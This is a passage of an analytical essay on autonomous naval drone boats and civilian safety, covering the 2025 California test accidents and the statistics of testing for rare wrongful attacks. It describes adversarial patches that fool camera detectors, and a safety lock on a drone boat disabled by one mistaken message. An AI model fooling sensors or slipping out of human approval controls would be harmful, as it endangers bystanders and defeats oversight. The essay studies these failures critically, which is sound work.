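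A patch that hides a boat from the camera doesn't hide it from radar, so a fleet can raise an alarm whenever radar detects something the camera doesn't. This is a good defence against patches, but a kayak can also trigger the alarm. If radar detects the hull but the kayak fills too few pixels for the camera to detect it, the paddler looks like an attacker with a patch.

Other defences also have drawbacks for small craft. Walter and colleagues altered images so that software detected objects that weren't there. Compressing the images reduced the error in the software's confidence from 0.71 to 0.44, while cross-checking reduced it to 0.57. But they warn that compression can blur distant vessels and buoys into the background. They also trained software on examples of patches, which reduced the error caused by patches only from 0.50 to 0.45 and made the software slightly less accurate on ordinary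 images. Cross-checking reduced the error caused by patches to zero, because neither radar nor AIS confirmed the false objects.

### Capture the flag

Real boats have also competed against opponents. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes trials from October 2023 on a test-bed called Aquaticus. Six teams from universities and defence laboratories played 22 games, totalling more than three and a half hours, with two autonomous boats per team. A boat scored one point for grabbing the opponent's flag and two more for bringing it home. Defenders could "tag" an intruder on their own side, which forced it to return to base.

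Some boats followed rules written by people. Others used *reinforcement learning*, in which software practises in simulation and learns from rewards for events such as tags and captures. The baseline was a simple default team in which one boat always attacked and one always circled the team's flag.

| Average per game | Default | Other written rules | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags grabbed | 3 | 4 | less than 1 |
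| Flags brought home | 1 | 2 | less than 1 |
| Opponents tagged | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 5 | 8 | less than 1 |

The winning team used a simple strategy in which both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, then both went back to tag it. The boats with learned strategies mostly stayed near their own flag or along the edges of the field. Beason and colleagues think a boat in training rarely discovered that attacking was rewarded, because it had to make a long series of moves before it received any reward for it.

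Strong winds and rough seas pushed several boats with learned control software over the boundary they had been staying close to. Changes to the test location also caused faults in the software's configuration files, and the software didn't work properly with the boats' collision-avoidance program.

The result is weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because the rule-writers improved their strategy during the first few days of the competition, whereas the learned boats had learned their behavior in simulation. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes how the games have since grown to three boats a side, with two learning-based teams among the opponents.

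The 2023 games show that an opponent and wind can expose behaviour that the designers never intended. They provide little evidence about the danger to the paddler, because every boat on the field was a player. Early Aquaticus games included people in motorised kayaks, but they were the robots' teammates.

### Guessing the opponent's tactics

Under one set of rules in the 2023 trials, each boat studied its opponent before choosing a plan. The boat waited about two minutes to see whether the opponent crossed the midline, then tested how aggressive the opponent was. A fleet that recognises its opponent's tactics early can choose a better defence.

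*Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which ten attackers used one of four tactics, which differed in whether the attackers communicated and how they steered. Unarmed defenders moved around to provoke a response, and a neural network guessed the tactic from the attackers' positions and velocities. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

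A network trained with anything from one to 15 defenders was right 75–94% of the time when two to five defenders took part. Another, trained on five patterns of defender movement, was right more than 90% of the time on all but the one in which the defenders headed straight for the attackers. Peltier and colleagues suggest that this gave the attackers little reason to manoeuvre, and so revealed little about their tactics. A boat that heads straight for the paddler may likewise frighten them and reveal little about their intentions.

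Accuracy also fell when conditions differed from those in training. Networks trained on a single pattern of movement did poorly on dissimilar patterns, and networks trained on clean data did poorly with noisy measurements, which jamming can cause. Training on a wider range of data helped in both cases.

But in every test, all the attackers used the same tactic, chosen from the four, and never switched, and the defenders had complete tracks. A real opponent has every reason to break these conditions. Because the network can only choose among attack tactics, even 94% accuracy wouldn't help the fleet tell attackers from fishing boats.

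### Should the fleet be predictable?

If the fleet always responds in the same way, an opponent can learn the response and exploit it. Walton and colleagues compare one form of this to a sheepdog, which controls a flock through the flock's own reactions. If the five boats always move to meet the nearest unknown contact, a decoy can pull them out of position, and the kayak may then meet a boat hurrying back to its post.

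Keeping a fleet's rules secret helps only for a while. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025), a simulated attacker watches where patrolling robots are and how long each location has gone unvisited. Without needing the robots' code, it trains a small neural network from scratch during the patrol to predict where an attack would succeed.

If the fleet can adapt to an opponent, its commander may not know what it will do. If each of five boats can switch among four roles, the fleet has 1,024 possible combinations of roles. Over three successive decisions, that makes more than a billion possible sequences, not counting differences in weather, traffic or the opponent's moves. If the fleet keeps learning at sea, the opponent also supplies some of the experience it learns from. After a week of encountering decoys disguised as fishermen, the fleet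 might learn to treat real fishermen as hostile.

One reply is to allow adaptation only within fixed limits, as with the Aquaticus boats. Whatever its strategy, every entry had to run two safety programs at all times. One brought the boat slowly back if it left the field, and the other stopped it if it came too close to another boat. The winning team also adapted without learning, by switching roles according to rules that a person could read.

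However, fixed limits can be exploited too. In the same trials, one team's rules called for driving an evasive opponent out of bounds, where the safety program would slow it down, and then taking its flag.

So designers should ask who would be harmed if an opponent exploited one of the fleet's rules. If the boats may vary their routes, spacing and roles but must always inspect a small craft before attacking it, an attacker can use the inspection to get closer, which endangers the drone boat and perhaps the sailors on the ship it is guarding. If the boats must instead attack any craft within 500 metres, an opponent can drive civilians towards the ship, and the boats would attack them. I would keep the rules about whom the fleet may attack fixed, and let it improvise only in how it moves.

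Predictable behavior also helps civilians, but not if it is kept secret. A navy can tell local paddlers in a public notice how far to stay from the ship and what to do if a drone boat approaches, but this works only if the boats reliably behave as the notice describes. Attackers can also use the notice to learn how the boats will behave.

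## What has gone wrong with real drone boats so far?

The two best-known accidents with American military drone boats happened during tests off California in the summer of 2025, with no opponent involved. In June, a drone boat capsized the boat towing it. In July, a drone boat ran into another that had stalled. The Pentagon was weeks away from its August deadline to deliver thousands of drones under its Replicator program.

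### The towing accident

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives the most detailed account in her book *Project Maven*. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. The drone was a GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies. The test was mainly of software, with some GARCs running a program from the defence contractor L3Harris and others running one from its rival Anduril.

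On June 23, at Channel Islands Harbor, events went as follows:

1. Support boats began towing the drones out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy off. A safety lock was meant to prevent the drones from switching into autonomy mode.
2. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on one of the L3Harris boats.
3. That boat's autonomy mode came on. Its software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every object, and there was a towboat at the other end of the rope.
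4. The drone sped off, still tied to the towboat. It alternately accelerated and slowed, and crossed back and forth in front of the towboat.
5. The towboat capsized and its captain fell into the water. He'd had no way to take control of the drone.
6. The drone turned back and came towards the capsized boat at speed. A second captain put his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked the man up.

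All this took three minutes, and the captain escaped without serious injury.

The 80-metre rule makes sense for a boat that is free to move. Manson doesn't give the length of the rope, but it was probably far shorter than 80 metres. A boat on a 20-metre rope can run its engine at full power in any direction and never get 80 metres away from the towboat, and every time it turns, it pulls the towboat in a new direction. So the software may have been following its rule correctly until the towboat capsized.

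The rule doesn't explain why the drone then came back, since a boat keeping its distance should have moved away. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

It is also unclear how the autonomy turned on. Disabling a lock doesn't normally start what it was blocking, and Manson says only that the mode "had somehow turned on". The Navy's account differs slightly. A spokesperson for the command involved, Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, said a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. One message may have both disabled the lock and turned on the autonomy, or there may have been a second fault that nobody has described. The spokesperson didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction,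 and the Navy doesn't seem to have published a final report.

The test team stopped work for a safety review and added new procedures. According to Isegoria's extract, the drone boats also got a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and the rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. The button guards against the kind of mistake made on the dock, and the display would have warned the towboat captain sooner. But none of these fixes would have let him stop the drone, or let the software detect that the drone was tied to something.

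L3Harris replied that the operator who caused the problem didn't work for the company, and that its software had shown it could control a mix of craft and equipment from different manufacturers. Both points may be true, but neither explains why one mistaken message was enough to remove the lock.

### The collision

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes the July accident. One boat stalled during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. The accident became public only because someone gave Reuters videos of it.

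The boats came from two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a BlackSea GARC, based on their appearance. In the footage, the GARC approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides up over the Corsair's foredeck and appears to keep going.

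Two things went wrong here, and the second matters more for the paddler. A boat stalled, which boats do. Then another boat failed to avoid a 24-foot object that was drifting in front of it, and a kayak is smaller and harder to detect. What this implies about the software depends on facts that nobody has made public:

- If a person was steering the GARC remotely, the collision is poor evidence about autonomous navigation.
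- If software was steering and didn't detect the Corsair, it would probably miss a kayak too.
- If the software had a planned route for the Corsair and assumed that the boat had moved on, better sensors might not have helped, because the fault was an out-of-date picture.
- If the test team had switched collision avoidance off, the question is who knew that it was off.

A person would have had little time to step in. BlackSea gives the GARC's range at a speed of 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). At that speed, a GARC covers 80 metres in about seven seconds. The officials were also busy with the stalled boat.

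The only explanation for the collision comes from one anonymous source with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) gives nearly the same explanation for the June accident, but it isn't independent confirmation. The only report attached to the entry is DefenseScoop's, which doesn't contain that explanation, so the database very probably took it from Reuters.

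After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris referred questions about the contract to the unit, which declined to comment. Toby Magsig, who oversees the company's autonomy software, said L3Harris "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of the product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

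The pause appears to be a response to the accidents, but it isn't a finding of fault. The Reuters report doesn't say whose software either boat was running in July. The Navy's drone-boat purchasing unit also came under review after a series of setbacks. The accidents can't have prompted the dismissal of its head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, because The Maritime Executive dates it to May, before either accident.

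Some of the people who ran Replicator think accidents like these are normal. According to the transcript of Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Aditi Kumar, formerly the second-in-command at the Defense Innovation Unit, said in August 2025 that the department was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats", and that this is what testing is. That is a reasonable defence of losing a few uncrewed boats, but a weaker one of the June accident, when a man was in the water and a second captain had to put his own boat in the drone's path.

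### Faults between the parts

The table separates what is known about each accident from what a single source alleges.

| Type of fault | June: towing accident | July: collision |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An operator on the dock sent the wrong message | One anonymous source alleges it; nobody has said who erred or how |
| Interface design | A single message could disable the lock; the drone didn't display its mode prominently; the towboat captain had no controls | Unknown |
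| Software | The distance rule ran on a boat that was tied to another; nobody has explained the turn back | Officials were working on a glitch in the stalled boat; nobody has explained why the other boat hit it |
| Communication between components | The anonymous source alleges a breakdown between onboard systems and external autonomy software | Same allegation |

The June accident happened because the drone's rule to stay 80 metres from other objects took effect while it was still under tow. Most parts of the operation made sense separately. It is reasonable to tow a drone out of a crowded harbour, to keep its autonomy locked on the way, and to have it keep its distance from other objects once it is free. Testing the L3Harris software in open water wouldn't have revealed the problem, and neither would testing BlackSea's hull.

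The Pentagon added to the number of places where this can happen by buying hulls from some companies and autonomy software from others. It then ran what Kumar described as a campaign to integrate them and test them in increasingly complex forms. Buying them separately lets a navy replace a bad program without replacing the boat, but each combination of hull, software and control station has its own connections that someone has to check.

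The June accident also suggests how the five boats could become more dangerous without any change in their classifier. If a software setting enforces human approval for attacks, and a mistaken message can switch it off, the fleet could become fully autonomous while its supervisors believe that nothing has changed. The next time a boat labels a kayak "attack craft", it could attack without asking a human. No public report describes this happening on an armed boat. But the lock in the June accident was also meant to keep a boat from acting on its own too early, and a single mistake on the dock removed it.

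### Have drone boats hit civilian vessels by mistake?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a drone boat selecting and attacking a civilian or neutral vessel by itself, or of a person steering one into such a vessel by mistake. Drones have hit civilian ships, but the public accounts usually leave out what kind of drone it was, who or what chose the target, and whether the attackers hit the ship they meant to.

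The sinking of the Turkish fishing boat Duru 67 is the case closest to the kayak. Turkey is neutral in the war between Russia and Ukraine. On June 5, 2026, two blasts hit the boat off Crimea, according to Arab News' *Black Sea drone attacks spell terror for Turkish sailors* (2026). Another trawler rescued the crew, but one of them died on the way back to Turkey, according to Focus' *Біля Криму після нападу затонуло турецьке судно*, which relays an Associated Press report. A survivor, Ahmet Ozlu, said the Turkish coastguard had told the crew that a Ukrainian drone hit them "by mistake". His brother said the boat had been flying its flag.

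Nobody claimed the attack, so the evidence that it was a mistake is one survivor's account of what the coastguard told him. Neither article says whether the drone was an aircraft or a boat, or how its operators controlled it. The crew found their captain on the bridge with a shrapnel wound to the neck, which fits an aerial drone somewhat better than a boat exploding at the waterline, but this is a guess. If it was an aerial drone with a human pilot, the case shows how easily a fishing boat can be destroyed in a war zone but is not evidence about drone boats.

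Most other attacks on merchant ships in the Black Sea look deliberate. Turkey's Chamber of Maritime Commerce counted 226 attacks on civilian and commercial vessels since the start of the war, 163 of them in the first eight months of 2026. Drone operators on both sides prefer to aim at the bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attack Kills Master, Injures Three Crewmembers in Black Sea* (2026). An operator who does that has usually decided to hit that ship. The attack may well be unlawful, but a better classifier wouldn't prevent it, because the operator didn't misidentify the vessel. The same is probably true of the September attack at Sochi described in The Maritime Executive's *UK-Made Drone Boat Was Used in Strike on Russian Supply Ship* (2026).

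A drone boat reportedly hit a neutral, Maltese-flagged merchant ship off Libya on November 22, 2026. Earlier that day, an explosion had sunk most of a Russian Navy corvette, the Merkury, at the Benghazi naval base. Two Libyan military sources told Reuters about the merchant ship and said Libyan forces had intercepted more than 20 other drone boats that evening, according to bdnews24's *Libya's eastern government suspects drone attack caused explosion on Russian ship* (2026). The ship's crew survived.

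With so many boats near a port at once, the attackers could easily have made a mistake, but they may have chosen the ship deliberately. Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington wrote of "a cargo ship reportedly transporting military equipment", without claiming the attack, according to Eurasia Review's *Libya Says Suspected Drone Boat Hit Russian Ship Near Benghazi* (2026). If that is the same ship, the attackers probably chose it for its cargo, and its Maltese flag wouldn't necessarily have protected it. Analysts who work from public data suggested it was a cargo ship called the Ascalon, but UNN's *New details have emerged about attacks on Russian warships* (2026) reports that nobody has definitively established which ship it was. Nobody has said publicly how the attackers controlled the boats.

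The record for the Gulf is no clearer. The Maritime Executive counts at least five militaries or organised groups that attacked shipping at scale within a year, in waters including the Red Sea, the Gulf of Oman and the Persian Gulf. Those attacks could include an unidentified mistake by a drone boat.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

Drone boats have attacked many targets, but software has rarely, if ever, chosen among them. Ukraine has by far the most experience, and its boats are primarily remote-controlled, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. The American strike on Bandar Abbas targeted a fixed site, a maintenance facility for submarines and ships. The GARC that hit the USS Peleliu in July 2026 belongs to a type that an operator either drives manually or gives a target to follow by radar, according to Military Times. Such a boat may follow the wrong vessel, but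 it doesn't choose which vessel to attack.

The lack of reported attacks on harmless vessels barely helps to tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that boats with permission to choose their own targets have met ten harmless vessels so far, and that they wrongly attack 1% of the harmless vessels they meet, which would be a terrible rate off a busy coast. The chance that they have made no mistakes so far is still 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If navies manage to hide half of all mistakes, the chance that the public has heard of none rises to about 95%, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe fleet.

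Navies withhold some information. T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first phase, said at the Brookings event that its full unclassified history was many years away because the department had decided not to reveal some aspects. In an interview with Manson published by the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman complained that the US government won't say which AI systems it uses in war or whether they work. No comparable American test accident seems to have become public in 2026, but the Navy didn't announce the July 2025 collision.

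Investigators may also be unable to tell afterwards whether a person or a program picked the target. A one-way attack boat destroys its own computer when it explodes, so there may be no record of the decision unless the boat transmitted its data first. The survivors of the Duru 67 were still waiting for an official answer from Ukraine more than three months later.

The California accidents don't show how often a drone boat would mistake a neutral vessel for a hostile one. The drone in June was supposed to be idle at the end of a rope, and its 80-metre rule applied to every object. In July, the only known object in the GARC's path was another boat in the same test. Neither the June drone nor the GARC was known to be sorting vessels into hostile and harmless, so the accidents didn't test that ability. They don't give a collision rate either, because the Navy hasn't published how many hours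 its boats ran without an accident.

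## How much can trials at sea establish?

Four of the U.S. Navy's larger drone ships, the prototypes Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner, spent August 2023 to January 2024 in a Pacific exercise, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). *SAS 2024* (Valenti, 2024) reports that they sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles and called at Pearl Harbor, Papua New Guinea, Yokosuka and Sydney.

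Captain Scot Searles, who managed the program, described several faults that came to light, in DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea*:

- Heavy rain could make a wave or a rain cloud look solid, so a ship would manoeuvre to avoid nothing.
- In rough seas, one heading produced more and more false contacts, and the ship kept dodging them.
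- A blocked antenna created a blind spot. When a contact came out of it, the ship reacted too slowly in its master's opinion.
- Ships with orders to stay in a box, or at a set distance and bearing, sometimes struggled to get back there.

Trials are good at finding faults like these, which are common and depend on how a particular hull, antenna, sea and program work together. The California trials exposed a bad connection between parts when one message unlocked a drone under tow. Trials also show the limits of the conditions in which ships can operate, which for these ships depended partly on the weather.

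Navies can also use trials to answer narrow questions about machinery. Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report* reports that Pentagon testers found reliability problems in a mine-sweeping drone boat, which the Navy says it has fixed. The Navy also ran a drone ship's engine system for 720 hours, according to NavyCRF's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program*. A test of that length, about a month, would probably reveal whether an engine tends to fail after a week.

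### Three divided by the number of encounters

A wrongful attack should be far rarer than a false contact in the rain, and rare events are hard to study in a trial. Suppose the five boats meet *n* harmless vessels and attack none of them. If they have a chance *p* of attacking each one, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible *p* is conventionally the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

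$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters with harmless vessels and no attacks, the *95% upper bound* on the attack rate is 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't rule out that the fleet attacks one harmless vessel in 100.

The last column of this table assumes that the fleet meets 1,000 neutral craft a day and that its true rate is as high as the bound:

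| Clean encounters | 95% upper bound | Wrongful attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days |
| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | 1 a year |

To be confident that the fleet will attack no more than one harmless vessel a year, the navy needs about three years' worth of encounters without such an attack. A trial that stages one encounter every ten minutes, eight hours a day, takes 625 days to reach 30,000.

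The boats also have to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If they wrongly attack in 1 in 10,000 encounters, they have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without an attack. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A single wrongful attack raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the navy would then need roughly 47,000 encounters in total, with no second attack, to establish the same bound as 30,000 without any.

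This tempts the team to explain the failure away and start again. Suppose the boats attack one harmless vessel in 100, and the team reruns a 300-encounter trial after every failure without making the boats any safer. By the fourteenth attempt, the team is more likely than not to have had a trial with no failures, and if it reports only that trial, the boats will look safe.

Testers can use a smaller trial if they measure each step that leads to an attack separately. If the software labels 1% of harmless craft as hostile, and operators wrongly approve an attack on 1% of those, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. Each step fails often enough for testers to count the failures in a trial of ordinary size. But they have to measure the operators' error rate on the craft that fooled the software. If a kayak at dusk looks like an attack craft to the operator too, and operators wrongly approve an attack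 in 30% of such cases, the combined rate is 1 in 333.

### What 10,000 hours can support

Searles told Valenti and others at a 2024 briefing that, over two years, the large prototypes had run under autonomous control for nearly 10,000 hours and more than 100,000 nautical miles without a collision, "real or simulated". This is a respectable record, but the true collision rate could still be as high as one in about 3,300 hours (the 95% upper bound, three divided by 10,000). Five boats patrolling around the clock log 120 boat-hours a day, so at that rate they would have a collision about every four weeks.

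Crews aboard also monitored the ships and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The record therefore comes from autonomous ships with sailors ready to take over, whereas the five boats would have nobody aboard.

During the 2023 exercise, the ships' masters disabled the autonomy 13 times, or once every eight days. Searles said that fewer than half of these cases were "actual concerns" and presented this as a sign that human captains can be over-cautious. Valenti (2024) replies in *Stormy seas* that what counts as an actual concern probably depends on who is judging. The log does not show whether a master who took over early prevented an accident or interrupted a manoeuvre that was about to work, and nobody can rerun the moment to find out.

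Crews intervened 157 times in all, as DefenseScoop reports:

| Reason | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Communications equipment, or the crew's convenience | 109 |
| Sensing and perception | 17 |
| Manoeuvring decisions | 9 |
| Hull, mechanical and electrical faults | 11 |
| Weather and other causes | 11 |

Valenti counts the nine manoeuvring cases among the 17 sensing cases, but the Navy's own rates suggest that the two groups were separate. Searles gave a rate of one autonomy-related intervention every four days, or one every 12 days in good weather. If the groups are separate, there were 26 interventions, which at four-day intervals cover 104 days. That is close to the 108 days that the nine manoeuvring cases cover at 12-day intervals. If the nine are among the 17, there were only 17 interventions, which at four-day intervals cover 68 days.

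The figure of one intervention per boat every 12 days leaves out false contacts caused by bad weather. Valenti argues that these should count, which would make it one every four days. Valenti is right about the five boats, because a program that mistakes a whitecap for an obstacle has trouble with faint, low objects such as kayaks. At that rate, a fleet of five would need help more than once a day on average.

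The most informative figures are for the COLREGs, the collision rules that applied in at least 183 of the four ships' encounters. The software handled over 80% of these as everyone expected. In about half of the rest, its behaviour was lawful but surprising, which Searles compared to a self-driving car braking suddenly on a motorway. That left 14 "inappropriate" interactions, a rate of 7.7%, with an upper bound of about 12%. Such faults were frequent enough for 183 encounters to give a useful estimate of their rate.

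But the estimate applies to large ships on long passages. The commander of the drone-ship unit told Breaking Defense (2024) that the longer transits were in "benign waters or uncontested waters". The published figures are also limited to navigation, so they don't show how often harmless vessels are misclassified as hostile.

### How a trial differs from the busy coast

The 3/*n* rule assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions in the trial resemble those where the boats will operate, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

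Thirty kayaks that cross the patrol line on one sunny afternoon share the same light, waves and software settings, so if the boats handle the first one correctly, they will probably handle the others correctly too. The formula that discounts boats with correlated errors gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the evidence. If encounters on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, 300 encounters over ten days provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 1% to about 4%.

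The role-players in the kayaks also differ from real paddlers. They have had a safety briefing, know that drone boats are nearby and probably carry a radio. They know that nobody will shoot them, so they have little reason to flee, and a trial with them may never set off the escalation loop that a frightened paddler can start.

Testers also withhold live weapons when people are in the water. The trial either stops at the decision to attack or records a signal in a log instead of firing, so it doesn't test the connection between the software and the weapon. An operator who knows that "approve" only adds a line to a log may also press it sooner, or pay less attention, than one who knows it can kill.

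A clean record against a past opponent does not establish a limit on what a new one can do, because opponents choose the conditions in which they attack.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews whether tests of major weapons were good enough. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, six partially adequate and four inadequate. The reasons some fell short included tested systems that differed from the ones troops would get, too little data, and fielding before any operational test. The office also listed safety restrictions and unrealistic conditions on test ranges among the limitations. It asked for ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with up-to-date stand-ins for the systems they would meet.

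### Too many combinations

Even a representative trial provides less evidence about kayaks than about vessels in general. If one contact in 100 is a kayak, 30,000 encounters without an attack include 300 with kayaks. The upper bound on the attack rate is 1 in 10,000 for all craft, but 1 in 100 for kayaks. Off a coast where the boats meet ten kayaks a day, an attack rate at that bound would mean an attack on a paddler every ten days. If a tenth of the kayaks in the trial came at dusk, the boats met 30 at dusk, and the bound for those encounters is about 10%.

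The navy could test each kind of situation separately, but the number of situations multiplies quickly:

- the number of boats still working, from one to five (5)
- sea states (6)
- types of traffic, such as kayaks, ferries or trawlers (8)
- light and weather (5)
- failures, such as a dead camera or a lost link (10)

That makes 12,000 combinations. To establish only that no combination has an error rate above 1%, the navy would need 300 error-free encounters for each, or 3.6 million in total. At 48 encounters a day, that would take about 205 years.

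Assuming only ten kinds of failure also makes testing look easier than it is. If each of the five boats has six parts that can fail, the fleet has 30 such parts. There are 30 ways for one part to fail, 435 for two and 4,060 for three. In total, there are more than a billion possible combinations of failed parts.

Testers don't need to try every combination, because many are harmless or nearly identical and a small set can cover the rest efficiently. Choosing that set is called *design of experiments*, and DOT&E recommends it for getting the most information out of limited tests. With the list above, a plan that includes every *pair* of conditions at least once needs as few as 80 runs, because the two longest lists have ten and eight entries. A plan that includes every set of three needs at least 480.

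Testing each pair of conditions once, such as a dead camera and a kayak, can reveal a fault that always occurs when the two are combined. It will probably miss a fault that occurs only one in 50 times the pair occurs, or one that also requires a third condition, such as dusk. The plan also covers only the conditions on its list. The June accident, in which a towboat capsized, depended on a rope between two boats, and a tester might well have left "tied to another boat" off the list before then.

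### When the software changes

If the five boats complete 30,000 clean encounters and their maker then installs a new version of the classifier, strictly speaking, none of those encounters tested the new version.

A new colour scheme for the operator's screen probably won't change the classifier's error rate, though it could hide a warning from the operator. But retraining the classifier on more photographs of trawlers can unintentionally shift its scores for kayaks.

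Moving existing functions to a new computer can also cause problems. DOT&E reports that when engineers moved the F-35 fighter's existing capabilities to upgraded hardware, the resulting software was unsuitable for formal operational testing.

The same report contains an example closer to the kayak problem. After the military tested a portable chemical weapons detector in 2024, the maker changed its software to improve detection and reduce false alarms, as one would want for the five boats. But DOT&E wrote that it couldn't evaluate the detector accurately until the military had retested the upgrades. By then, DOT&E had removed the program from its oversight list, saying that development had stabilised.

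Retesting everything after every update isn't practical. If the boats get a new version each month, a trial that collects 1,000 encounters a day will have about 30,000 by the time the next version arrives. A navy has to either update less often or accept less evidence about each version. The choice is difficult in wartime, when an opponent who has found a weakness gives the navy a strong reason to change the software quickly.

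Recordings of old encounters can provide some evidence about a new version. The maker can run the new classifier on the sensor data from all 30,000 encounters and have people examine every contact whose label changed. If only 12 labels changed, they could do this in a morning. But the recordings show how paddlers reacted to the old version. If the new version makes a boat approach faster or from another side, paddlers would react differently, and only new encounters can show how.

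### Who checks the tests?

Somebody has to decide whether a trial was realistic, whether an intervention was an "actual concern", and whether a failure counts. For the 2023 exercise, the program's manager made the published judgements. He was open about the faults, but program managers have schedules to meet, which can give them a reason to judge leniently. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983 to provide independent assessments.

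In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the cuts in June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) includes these figures:

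| | Before the cut | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts for naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| All civilian posts listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the total before the cut are higher, including the 126 authorised posts given in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended.

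Staff told the auditors that they now covered more programs, often outside their expertise. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In one small example from its own report, DOT&E couldn't observe a cybersecurity test of office software because it was short of staff.

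GAO concluded that the cuts make it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls will reach troops, but it did not identify any that had. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the armed services still run their own tests. Inadequate testing also predates the cuts. DOT&E judged a similar share of tests adequate in fiscal 2025 as in the previous nine years.

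The bigger gap for drone boats may be in which programs DOT&E reviews. Its fiscal 2024 report covered a Marine Corps drone boat, according to Defense Daily's *Marine Corps To Shift LRUSV To Major Capability Pathway in 2027*. The fiscal 2025 report's table of contents lists none, although the chapter on the Littoral Combat Ship could include the mine-sweeping boats that ship carries. The office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

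In 2026 DOT&E put its annual reports behind a login for Defense Department personnel, so outsiders now have less evidence about how weapons perform in tests. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a list of radar faults, but the restriction also keeps outsiders from learning whether a boat passed a realistic test.

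Meanwhile, the Navy is buying drone vessels faster. Two Navy officials told the Senate that the service would skip further government prototypes of medium-sized vessels (Gassler and Trinque, 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). Companies that complete a demonstration at sea become eligible for production contracts without further competition. Proposals were due on April 17, 2026, with tests on the water by the end of September, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes*. Even with 48 staged encounters every day between those dates, a vessel would have met only about 8,000 others. If it wrongly attacked none of them, the trials would show with 95% confidence only that its rate of wrongful attacks was below about 1 in 2,700 encounters.

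The earlier PRIME request for small interceptors has also led to sea tests. The shipbuilder HII announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had recognised its PRIME project as complete after tests of two boats, according to Intelligence Community News' *Watcher sUSV passes DoW test*. Testing two boats can show that a design navigates and that a pair can cooperate, but not what happens when five crowd around one contact.

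### Releasing the fleet in stages

A navy doesn't have to collect all its evidence before the boats leave harbour. It can begin with uses in which a mistake does little harm and let the boats do more as their record grows:

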